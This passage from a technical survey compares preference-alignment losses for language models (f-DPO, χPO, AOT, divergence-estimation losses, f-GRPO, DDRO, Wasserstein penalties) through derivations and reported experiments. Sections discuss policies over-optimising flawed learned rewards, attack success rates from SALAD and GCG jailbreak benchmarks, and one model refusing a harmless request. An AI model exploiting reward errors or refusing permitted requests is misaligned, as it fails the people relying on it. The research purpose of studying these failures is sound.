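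The target policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $(f')^{-1}\big((r-\lambda)/\beta\big)$, a form that *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also uses. Wang and colleagues first write a version that divides by $Z(x)$ instead of subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward, but that version is correct only for reverse KL. For other divergences, adding the same constant to every reward would change the policy it gives.

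The derivation requires a reference model that gives every response some probability, and an $f'$ that is invertible and undefined at zero. Reverse KL, forward KL and Jensen-Shannon qualify. Their $f'$ falls to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, so no finite reward difference can reduce a response's probability to zero. Total variation fails because its $f'$ takes only two values, and chi-squared fails because its $f'$ is finite at zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) gives the general rule that a response gets exactly zero probability when $(r-\lambda)/\beta$ is no higher than $f'(0)$. The policy then no longer determines that response's reward, because any lower reward would also give zero probability.

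*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the function's slope has a limit at zero, the exact requirement is that this limit be minus infinity. The function does not have to be convex.

### How the penalty shapes the target

The three responses from the first section have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The same $\beta$ gives penalties of different strengths under different generators, so the table rescales the generators to penalize small departures from the reference model equally. It uses half the chi-squared generator and twice Wang and colleagues' Jensen-Shannon generator, which omits the usual factor of one half.

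| Penalty | Slope $f'(u)$ | Target A / B / C, β = 1 | Target A / B / C, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $\log u+1$ | 28% / 38% / 34% | 0.2% / 5% / 95% |
| Forward KL | $-1/u$ | 27% / 25% / 48% | 7% / 7% / 85% |
| Jensen-Shannon | $2\log\frac{2u}{1+u}$ | 26% / 29% / 45% | 1% / 4% / 95% |
| Chi-squared | $u-1$ | 30% / 45% / 25% | 0% / 45% / 55% |

Forward KL keeps some probability on the responses the reference model already writes. At $\beta=0.25$ it leaves A, the worst response, at 7%, while reverse KL leaves it at 0.2%. But forward KL does little to limit how much probability a favoured response gains. Its slope never rises above zero, however far C's probability climbs, so at $\beta=1$ it gives C more than reverse KL does. Chi-squared's slope, by contrast, rises in proportion to the ratio, so it heavily penalises multiplying a rare response's probability many times over, but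 it can let a poor response's probability fall to zero. At $\beta=0.25$ the chi-squared target gives A zero probability, and the target would be the same for any A reward below 0.625.

These slopes also affect training. Under forward KL, raising the chosen response can add at most $\beta$ to the difference inside the loss. With $\beta=0.1$, fitting a 70% preference requires a difference of 0.85, so the rejected response has to fall below about 12% of its reference probability, whatever happens to the chosen one. This may partly explain why forward KL did badly in Wang and colleagues' test on dialogue data. Its alignment accuracy was 54%, compared with 67% for reverse KL, although its output had higher entropy. Jensen-Shannon came close to reverse KL on both measures.

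Changing the penalty is harder in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that subtracting a forward KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward made training unstable, because these penalties vary over a much wider range than reverse KL. Treating the penalty as a separate term in the loss gave better results.

### Why KL can be too weak against reward errors

One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward, which are worst on responses unlike those people have judged. If the penalty is too weak, the learned reward can keep rising while true quality falls, a failure called over-optimisation. DPO can also over-optimise, because its implicit reward is learned too.

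The learned score improves even if the true reward drops. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, under a KL penalty, the best achievable gain in reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the forward and reverse KL between the old and new policies. That sum is positive whenever the policy has changed. The shortfall in true reward grows as the reward model's errors grow and as $\beta$ shrinks. The paper also proves that combining several reward models reduces this shortfall.

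Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether over-optimisation comes from missing data or from poor use of the data. In their example with four possible responses, the reference model writes a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability $1/(2n)$, and a worthless filler response has the remaining probability. With $n$ preference pairs, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears. The data then don't show which rare response is better, and the learned reward may be higher for the bad one. No method could reliably find the good rare response in that case, but a cautious method could still choose the safe one.

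A KL penalty is too weak to guarantee that overrated responses stay rare. If rewards range from 0 to 1, it lets a response's probability grow by a factor of up to roughly $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.05$ that factor is nearly 500 million, easily enough for an overrated response to go from almost zero probability to dominating the model's output.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The combined generator is $\tfrac12(u-1)^2+u\log u$, and, leaving out a constant that cancels, its slope is

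$$\phi(u)=u+\log u.$$

χPO is DPO with $\phi$ in place of the logarithm. It also clips the difference inside the loss to keep very large ratios from dominating. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the chi-squared part limits the growth of a response's probability to a factor of roughly $1+1/\beta$, or 21 at $\beta=0.05$. The KL part, at any positive weight, keeps every probability above zero, so that the f-DPO derivation applies. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) combines the two penalties for the same reason.

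The change in the loss effectively makes $\beta$ increase with $u$, the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A small rise in the response's log-probability adds $\beta$ times that rise to its implicit reward in DPO, but $\beta(1+u)$ times the rise in χPO. This multiplier is twice DPO's at the start of training, when $u = 1$, and ten times DPO's once the response is nine times as likely as under the reference model. The policy can therefore fit a preference with a smaller increase in probability.

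For $n=1000$, the two penalties give these target policies when the learned reward has picked the wrong rare response:

| β | KL: safe response | KL: overrated response | Mixed: safe response | Mixed: overrated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 94% | 3% | 86% | 0.2% |

With $\beta=0.15$, KL also does well here, and the mixed penalty starts to hold the policy too close to the reference model. So this example shows only that KL needs a larger $\beta$. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate construction, DPO does badly at every $\beta$. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term does not fix this.

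### What the theorem guarantees

The argument for chi-squared depends on coverage, a measure of how well the reference model's responses represent those of another policy:

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$C$ equals the chi-squared divergence plus one when the divergence is defined with the generator $(u-1)^2$. A low $C$ means good coverage. In the four-response example, $C$ is $2$ for a model that always writes the safe response and $2n$ for one that always writes the good rare response.

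If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\epsilon^2$ on responses from the reference model, then by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average error on responses from $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\epsilon$. This possible overestimate exceeds a penalty of $\beta C(\pi)$ by at most $\epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, whatever the policy. A KL penalty does not give such a bound in general because KL can stay small while $C(\pi)$ becomes enormous.

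The theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\bar\pi$. If $J$ is the average true reward, then with a suitable $\beta$ and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\bar\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\bar\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant. The important term is $C(\bar\pi)$, because it means that only the comparison policy $\bar\pi$ has to be well covered, a condition called single-policy coverage. Guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could choose. χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data represent well, but the theorem guarantees little about an excellent answer that the reference model almost never writes.

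The bound shows how errors scale but doesn't predict their size. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs. With $R=5$, the factor $e^{2R}$ alone is about 22,000. The best $\beta$ also depends on the coverage of $\bar\pi$, which is unknown. Without knowing it, the guarantee is weaker because the bound grows with $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C}$.

The assumptions are also demanding. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a single-policy guarantee for preferences in general. Both responses in each pair must come from the reference model, which is often untrue of public datasets. The policy class must include the target policy, and differences in implicit reward must be bounded for every policy in the class, even between responses that appear nowhere in the data. The loss does not enforce this bound on unseen responses. Pipano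 and colleagues show that the same f-DPO loss follows, for every suitable $f$, from an objective that penalises departures from the reference model only on the responses in the dataset.

Other theoretical work narrows the claim that KL is too weak. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but subtracts an explicit allowance for uncertainty from the estimated reward, and then needs only single-policy coverage. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reaches a similar result for forward KL. For chi-squared and other penalties whose slope keeps rising at some minimum rate, Zhao and colleagues need neither the allowance nor a coverage condition. But they measure success by reward minus the penalty, whereas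 Huang and colleagues measure true reward alone. The weakness thus lies in relying on KL alone to account for uncertainty, but explicit uncertainty estimates are hard to compute for a large language model.

Collecting new preferences during training also helps, because people can then correct the reward on the kinds of outputs the policy is starting to produce. In this setting, Wu and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in the penalised objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds for every suitable $f$, with a constant factor that depends on the divergence.

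### What the experiments showed

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. They used three random seeds and had GPT-4o judge the summaries.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

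The difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise at the usual DPO setting (first row). χPO's advantage appears with longer training or a very small $\beta$. Some of that advantage may come from a stronger penalty at the same nominal $\beta$, since χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model. Comparing the two methods at equal distance from the reference model, or using larger values of $\beta$ for DPO, would separate the effect of the penalty's shape from the effect of its strength.

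Pipano and colleagues found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same task. After one epoch, χPO beat the starting model 51.2% of the time and DPO 51.8%. After four epochs, χPO had slipped to 48.3% and DPO to 34.7%. χPO limited the damage from overtraining, but neither method improved much on the starting model.

### A safer policy is not necessarily a more varied one

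The theorem is about average reward, so a policy that always gives the same good answer can satisfy it. In the four-response example, the policy trained with the mixed penalty avoids over-optimisation at $\beta=0.05$ by giving the safe response 99.4% of the time, compared with half the time for the reference model.

Kim and colleagues found that, in practice too, a safer divergence can produce less varied responses. In their dialogue test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the chi-squared version of f-DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses more often than DPO did, but its entropy was lower (2.37 against 2.80). Its distinct-1 was also lower (0.279 against 0.336), although its self-BLEU was slightly better.

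Chi-squared can produce more variety than reverse KL. In the earlier table, at $\beta=0.25$, it splits the probability almost evenly between B and C, while reverse KL gives 95% to C. The effect on variety depends on the rewards, the reference model and $\beta$, so a developer who wants varied answers has to measure variety directly.

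## How can chosen and rejected responses be compared as whole distributions?

f-DPO and χPO still need two responses to the same prompt. Many products collect something simpler: a user marks a single response as good or bad, and nobody judges a second one. This gives two collections of prompts with responses, one chosen and one rejected, which we can treat as samples from two distributions, $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$. The methods below compare these two distributions with each other. The policy is neither of them. It gives each response a score, usually the implicit reward $\hat r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and training adjusts the policy so that the scores separate the two collections.

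The best-known loss for such data is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) simplifies the loss to $\sigma(-\hat r)$ for a chosen response and $\sigma(\hat r)$ for a rejected one, omitting the reference point that the full version subtracts from $\hat r$. Both curves are steepest at $\hat r=0$, with a slope of magnitude 0.25, and nearly flat at $\hat r=\pm4$, with a slope of magnitude 0.018. A chosen response that the policy scores very low therefore has almost no effect on training, which limits the harm from a wrong label but also keeps the policy from learning much from a correct one.

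### Stochastic dominance

Alignment via optimal transport (AOT), the method of Melnyk and colleagues, starts from a condition on the two sets of scores. Write $Q(t)$ for the quantile function of a set of numbers, so that $Q(0.5)$ is the median and $Q(0.9)$ is the value that 90% of them do not exceed. A distribution $U$ has first-order stochastic dominance over $V$ if

$$Q_U(t)\ge Q_V(t)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

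This is a stronger condition than a higher average. The worst chosen responses must score at least as high as the worst rejected ones, the median chosen response at least as high as the median rejected one, and so on up to the best.

Training cannot enforce the condition directly, because counting violations gives no gradient. AOT replaces the count with a smooth penalty $h$ on each gap between quantiles:

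$$\int_0^1 h\big(Q_U(t)-Q_V(t)\big)\,dt,\qquad h(z)=\log(1+e^{-\beta z}).$$

For a convex $h$, this integral equals the minimum transport cost from $U$ to $V$, where $h(u-v)$ is the cost of moving a unit from $u$ to $v$. Because the scores are single numbers, we can find an optimal plan by sorting both lists and matching them in order, lowest with lowest.

Take three chosen responses with log-ratios of 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3, paired in the data with rejected ones at 0.5, −0.1 and −0.8.

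| | Chosen minus rejected | Average loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As paired in the data | −0.3, 1.1, 0.5 | 0.54 |
| After sorting | 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.50 |

The first pair is in the wrong order, but after sorting, every chosen value exceeds its rejected counterpart. DPO would put the most weight on that first pair (0.57, against 0.25 and 0.38 for the others). AOT spreads its weight almost evenly, at 0.38, 0.43 and 0.38.

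The loss is a transport cost. It equals $\log 2$ when the two distributions are identical and falls as the chosen scores rise above the rejected ones, so training does not bring the distributions together.

### What sorting gains and what it ignores

Sorting removes the need for pairs, which helps where only single ratings exist, but it ignores which response answered which prompt. Suppose four chosen responses score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their rejected partners score 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 0.5. The rejected response scores higher in three of the four pairs, but the sorted rejected scores are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, so dominance holds at every rank.

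If every chosen response scores higher than its own rejected partner, the distribution of chosen scores also dominates the distribution of rejected scores. So where pairs exist, dominance is a weaker condition than the one DPO trains for, even though Melnyk and colleagues present it as something pairwise training lacks. Comparing scores across prompts also means that $Z(x)$ no longer cancels, as it does when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so part of the difference between two scores may come from the prompts.

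AOT also has a paired version, which computes the log-odds of each chosen response over its rejected one under both the policy and the reference model. It trains the policy so that its distribution of log-odds stochastically dominates the reference model's. Paired AOT subtracts from each policy value the reference value with the same rank in the batch, whereas DPO subtracts the reference value for the same pair.

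The sorted and unsorted losses differ only because $h$ is curved. If $h$ were a straight line, every matching would give the same total, because the differences always have the same sum. Melnyk and colleagues use $\beta=0.01$, which keeps $h$ nearly straight until log-ratios differ by about 100. AOT and DPO should therefore behave almost identically early in training.

### How AOT performed

The main test fine-tuned Merlinite-7B, an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback, a public set of more than 60,000 preference pairs. Unpaired AOT used the same data without the pairing between chosen and rejected responses. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates. The second column gives their mean and standard deviation over four rounds of training and evaluation, scored by a cheaper judge.

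| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Llama 3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3% | 48.1% ± 0.4 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9% | 46.8% ± 1.5 |
| IPO | 27.7% | 45.7% ± 1.6 |
| DPO | 27.4% | 39.2% ± 2.4 |
| KTO | 24.9% | 33.8% ± 1.2 |
| Before training | 17.1% | 28.8% |

AOT's lead over DPO is well outside the spread between runs, but its lead over IPO is much less secure, particularly for paired AOT. With four other starting models, unpaired AOT beat DPO by 2.7 to 5.8 points, again with Llama as the judge. It also beat paired AOT on four of the five models, so discarding the pairing did no obvious harm. On Merlinite, unpaired AOT and DPO scored within half a point of each other on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

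AOT is meant to work without paired responses, so data that never had pairs are a fairer test of it. Melnyk and colleagues split two sets of individually rated responses into chosen and rejected at the median rating of each set. After training on one set, the AOT model scored 56.3% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the KTO model scored 43.5%. In the other eleven comparisons, the two methods scored within 0.7 points of each other. Melnyk and colleagues report no win rates for these models.

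AOT sorts within each batch, so a small batch gives a rough estimate of the two distributions. Win rates rose with batch size up to 35 responses per processor, the most that fit in memory.

Melnyk and colleagues report no measure of diversity. The word "distributional" is no reason to expect diverse responses, because the loss takes one number per response and does not account for how responses to a prompt differ from one another.

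### Preference losses as estimates of a divergence

AOT compares two distributions of scores. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, interpret several existing losses as comparisons of the response distributions themselves. They use a standard formula that turns an f-divergence into a search over functions $T$, each of which assigns a number to every response:

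$$D_f(\mu_w,\mu_l)=\sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu_w}[T(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_l}[f^*(T(y))]\Big\},\qquad f^*(s)=\sup_{u}\{su-f(u)\}.$$

Any permitted $T$ gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the bound from the best one, $T=f'(\mu_w/\mu_l)$, equals the divergence. In the earlier example, 60% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers use bullet points, and we assume the two sources don't differ in any other way. For total variation, $f^*(s)=s$ and $T$ has to stay between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The best $T$ is $\tfrac12$ for answers with bullet points and $-\tfrac12$ for the rest. It averages 0.1 over chosen answers and −0.3 over rejected ones, and the difference, 0.4, is the total variation.

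To make this a training loss, one builds $T$ from the policy. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, set $T=g(\hat r)$, where $g$ is an increasing function that keeps $T$ in its permitted range:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_w}\big[g(\hat r)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_l}\big[f^*(g(\hat r))\big].$$

Different divergences give different losses. The table leaves out constants and scale factors. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) trains the implicit reward to classify single responses as chosen or rejected. Haldar's group derived the KLDO loss from the KL divergence.

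| Loss | Divergence | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | $-\sigma(\hat r)$ | $\sigma(\hat r)$ |
| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$ | $-\log\sigma(-\hat r)$ |
| KLDO | $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_w\,\|\,\mu_l)$ | $-\hat r$ | $e^{\hat r-1}$ |
| No separate name | $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_l\,\|\,\mu_w)$ | $e^{-\hat r}$ | $\hat r$ |

DPO does not fit the formula, because it subtracts one reward from the other before applying the logistic function. Haldar and colleagues therefore define a separate divergence for it.

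The data fix the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, so the true divergence between them doesn't change during training. Training raises the policy's estimate of that divergence from below, whereas training towards a target lowers the policy's divergence from the target. If chosen and rejected responses do not overlap at all, the best $\hat r$ is infinite under every loss in the table. Hard labels cause the same problem for DPO.

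The best reward $\hat r$ is $\log(\mu_w/\mu_l)$ for BCO and, up to a constant, for KLDO. If the policy could match this reward, it would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mu_w/\mu_l)^{1/\beta}$, which is also DPO's solution when chosen and rejected responses come from two independent sources. Like DPO, these losses therefore reward a difference in style between the sources as if it were a difference in quality. KTO's optimum is cruder because total variation depends only on whether a response is more common among the chosen or the rejected. The ideal reward is plus infinity in the first case and minus infinity in the second.

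### A complication: probabilities must add up to one

In the formula, $T$ can be any function, but a policy can produce only some choices of $\hat r$, because its probabilities must sum to one. This restriction does not matter in DPO, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the DPO loss unchanged, but the same shift does change the losses in the table.

Suppose the reference model uses bullet points in 40% of answers and $\beta=1$. The formula for the optimal policy gives 80% bullet points, but minimising the BCO loss in the table over actual policies gives 73%. BCO as published subtracts one offset from every reward, and the right offset brings the answer back to 80%. However, different prompts may need different offsets. These losses therefore estimate a divergence exactly only if each prompt has its own free constant or the reference model happens to make one offset right for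 every prompt.

*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) interprets RLHF and DPO as maximising mutual information through the Donsker-Varadhan bound on KL, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_w}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}_{\mu_l}[e^T]$. Adding a constant to $T$ does not change this bound, so a single overall offset is not a problem, but offsets that differ between prompts still are.

### From labels to scores: f-GRPO

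f-GRPO, from February 2026, applies the same idea to responses with numerical rewards. The policy samples a group of responses, and those with above-average reward play the part of the chosen ones while those below average play the rejected. Each response also gets a weight that grows with the size of its reward (or shrinks with it, on the rejected side) and corrects for how often the policy writes it.

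Haldar and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples and a suitable $g$, each round removes every below-average response, until only responses with the maximum reward remain. Ordinary GRPO only makes below-average responses less likely. The proof depends little on the divergence, because the distributions of above-average and below-average responses never overlap, so every f-divergence between them is at its maximum whatever the rewards are.

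The f-GRPO experiments used Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained separately on three sets of mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Each of six f-GRPO versions, one per divergence, was compared with GRPO on every combination of model and dataset. f-GRPO had the better average rank across five tests in 30 of the 36 comparisons, but the margins were small. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on LIMR, a set of harder problems, GRPO averaged 37.4% accuracy over the five tests, and the f-GRPO versions averaged between 37.5% and 38.6%.

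The differences were much larger in a safety test. Each training prompt had a compliant answer and a refusal, and the refusal was the chosen response for harmful prompts. The next table shows the attack success rate against the trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, for harmful requests from the SALAD benchmark and for requests with an optimised adversarial string (GCG). Utility is the average score on three general tests. The hybrid loss combines the loss on labelled responses with f-GRPO, which uses a learned reward model.

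| Loss | SALAD attacks | GCG attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.9% | 37.2% | 47.9% |
| KTO | 68.4% | 21.3% | 48.6% |
| Total variation | 39.0% | 11.6% | 47.7% |
| BCO | 45.0% | 14.3% | 48.2% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 54.0% | 16.7% | 48.1% |
| Chi-squared | 16.2% | 0.0% | 48.2% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_l\,\|\,\mu_w)$ | 8.8% | 1.2% | 47.1% |
| Hybrid, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_l\,\|\,\mu_w)$ | 4.8% | 0.0% | 46.6% |
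| GRPO alone | 66.5% | 62.2% | 44.3% |

KTO and the total variation loss supposedly estimate the same divergence, but SALAD attacks succeeded 68% of the time against models trained with one and 39% against models trained with the other. BCO and the Jensen-Shannon loss also differ, in the opposite direction. Offsets and scale factors evidently matter about as much as the choice of divergence, although they are only details in the theory.

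None of these tests directly measures refusals of harmless requests, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from refusing more requests of every kind. A smaller model trained with GRPO alone did refuse a harmless request to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, while its hybrid counterpart answered.

### From pairs to rankings: f-RPO

In October 2026, Haldar, Xing and Song extended the account to rankings of several responses in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. Their loss, f-RPO, draws a preferred response from the ranking, favouring high ranks, and compares it with a lower-ranked response, favouring those much further down. With five responses, the ranks contribute as follows.

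| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the preferred distribution | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Share of the less-preferred distribution | 0% | 4% | 13% | 29% | 54% |

So a response ranked in the middle appears in both the chosen and rejected distributions, in proportions that reflect its rank. With two responses, f-RPO reduces to the earlier loss on chosen and rejected responses.

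In the experiments, five models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model ranked the answers. On AlpacaEval, each trained model was compared with its own untrained base version, so these win rates are much easier to achieve than those in the AOT test. PL-DPO extends DPO to rankings, and Mallows-RCPO is another ranking loss.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
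| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| f-RPO, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_l\,\|\,\mu_w)$ | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
| PL-DPO | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

Haldar and colleagues also checked whether a trained model's probabilities put the five answers in the right order. For a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the rank correlation (1 for a perfect match, 0 for none) was 0.03 before training, 0.10 with pairwise DPO and 0.11 with PL-DPO. It was 0.15 with total variation, 0.16 with $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_l\,\|\,\mu_w)$, and 0.09 to 0.10 with the other four divergences. So divergence estimation improved the ordering more than pairwise DPO and PL-DPO only with two of the six divergences.

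Their theory does not explain why total variation is one of the two. They prove that the ideal reward never scores a worse response above a better one. But it may score them equally, and under total variation it gives the same score to all responses on the same side of the line.

### Aiming at the chosen distribution itself

The losses so far move the policy away from rejected responses as well as towards chosen ones, so the policy can overshoot the chosen distribution. If 60% of chosen and 20% of rejected answers use bullet points, BCO's ideal policy uses them 80% of the time at $\beta=1$ and almost always at $\beta=0.1$. Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO) targets the chosen distribution, so its ideal policy uses them 60% of the time.

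Higuchi and Suzuki assume that the reference model wrote all the responses and that people liked the same share $t$ of them on every prompt, so that $\pi_{\text{ref}}=t\mu_w+(1-t)\mu_l$. The reference model and the ratio $\mu_l/\mu_w$ then determine $\mu_w$. DDRO fits this ratio with a Bregman divergence, the tool that Kim and colleagues use for the odds of a preference within a pair. With $t=\tfrac12$ and $u=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the logistic version of the loss is

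$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_w}[\log u]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_l}[\log(2-u)].$$

The DDRO objective has its minimum at $\pi=\mu_w$, without assuming a Bradley-Terry model or anything else about how people choose. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the policy converges to $\mu_w$ as the data grow, which they call statistical consistency. But supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses has the same property, so any benefit of DDRO must come from what the rejected responses add when data are limited. Their error bound helps little in judging that benefit, because it divides by the square of the smallest probability of any preferred response, which is extremely small for long text.

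The second term becomes infinite as $u$ approaches 2, so DDRO can at most double the probability of a response when $t=\tfrac12$. This limit follows from the assumption, since a response that makes up a given share of the chosen half must already have at least half that share in the reference model. DDRO therefore cannot make a rare good answer common. The assumption is also doubtful for UltraFeedback, which supplied the data for the experiments, because other models wrote its responses.

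The steep slope near the limit caused sudden spikes in the gradient. Higuchi and Suzuki fixed them by passing each response's loss through a function that flattens large values, but this changes the solution. In the bullet-point example, ignoring an extra KL penalty, the modified loss keeps falling past 60% and is lowest at the limit of 80%. The consistency theorem therefore does not apply to the version they tested. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) instead compares $\mu_w$ with a mixture of $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$. If the mixture is half $\mu_w$, the ratio cannot exceed 2. The paper also proves a tighter convergence guarantee than DDRO's.

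Higuchi and Suzuki tested DDRO on three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, which range from 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. DDRO matched or beat KTO and BCO on four of five benchmarks, and KTO was slightly ahead on the fifth, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. When they split a paired dataset into single responses, DDRO did about as well as DPO with the pairs intact.

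## What does a Wasserstein distance add?

As the "cat" and "kitten" example in the first section showed, a Wasserstein distance can count a switch between similar words as a smaller change, which no f-divergence can do. AOT does not use this advantage, because it transports only scores. The transport methods below work with tokens or whole training examples, so each needs a cost function for changing one piece of text into another.

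### A transport penalty on each token

Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), a method from Na and colleagues, changes RLHF's penalty for moving away from the reference model. At each position in a response sampled from the policy, it measures how far probability must move in total to turn the policy's next-token distribution into the reference model's, given the same preceding text. Moving a unit of probability from one token to another adds the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. These embeddings come from the supervised fine-tuned model and stay fixed.

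The exact distance requires solving a linear programme with one unknown for every pair of tokens, or 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. WPR uses a smoothed version, the Sinkhorn distance, which favours plans that spread probability over many moves:

$$\min_{P}\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,(\log P_{ij}-1).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the amount that moves between token $i$ in the policy's distribution and token $j$ in the reference model's, and $C_{ij}$ is the cost per unit. A larger $\lambda$ means less smoothing. The rows of $P$ must add up to the policy's probabilities $\pi_i$, and the columns to the reference probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref},j}$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\phi_i$ for each row and $\psi_j$ for each column, the best plan satisfies

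$$C_{ij}+\frac{1}{\lambda}\log P_{ij}=\phi_i+\psi_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_{ij}=e^{\lambda\phi_i}\,e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}\,e^{\lambda\psi_j}.$$

Putting this back into the first formula gives the distance in its dual form:

$$\sum_i\pi_i\,\phi_i+\sum_j\pi_{\text{ref},j}\,\psi_j-\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The first sum is an average over tokens that the policy generates, so $\phi$ can replace the $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ used in ordinary RLHF. Each sampled token $i$ receives a penalty of $\beta\phi_i$. Na and colleagues then train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

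They drop the second sum, calling it constant with respect to the policy, although it depends on the policy through $\psi$. Dropping it does no harm for the current token, because the effects of small changes in $\phi$ and $\psi$ cancel at the optimum. But the sum also varies with the text so far, so omitting it distorts the policy's training signal about which early tokens lead to large departures later.

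The Sinkhorn algorithm finds $\phi$ by writing the plan as $P_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$, with $K_{ij}=e^{-\lambda C_{ij}}$, and rescaling rows and columns in turn:

1. Compute $K$ once before training. At each position, start with every $u_i$ and $v_j$ equal to 1.
2. Set $u_i=\pi_i/\sum_jK_{ij}v_j$, which makes the rows add up correctly.
3. Set $v_j=\pi_{\text{ref},j}/\sum_iK_{ij}u_i$, which corrects the columns but disturbs the rows a little.
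4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\phi$ changes by less than 0.0001, or up to a fixed limit (10 rounds for summaries, 50 for dialogue).
5. Set $\phi_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log u_i$.

(The published algorithm has a minus sign in the last step. That contradicts the paper's own derivation and would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model.)

Two truncations make this computation practical. The algorithm lets probability move from each token only to its 512 nearest neighbours. At each position, it also keeps only the 128 most probable tokens under each model, plus the sampled token, and combines the remaining probability into one dummy entry. Training then takes about 2.5% longer than with a KL penalty, though peak memory on one processor rises from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

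### What the penalty permits

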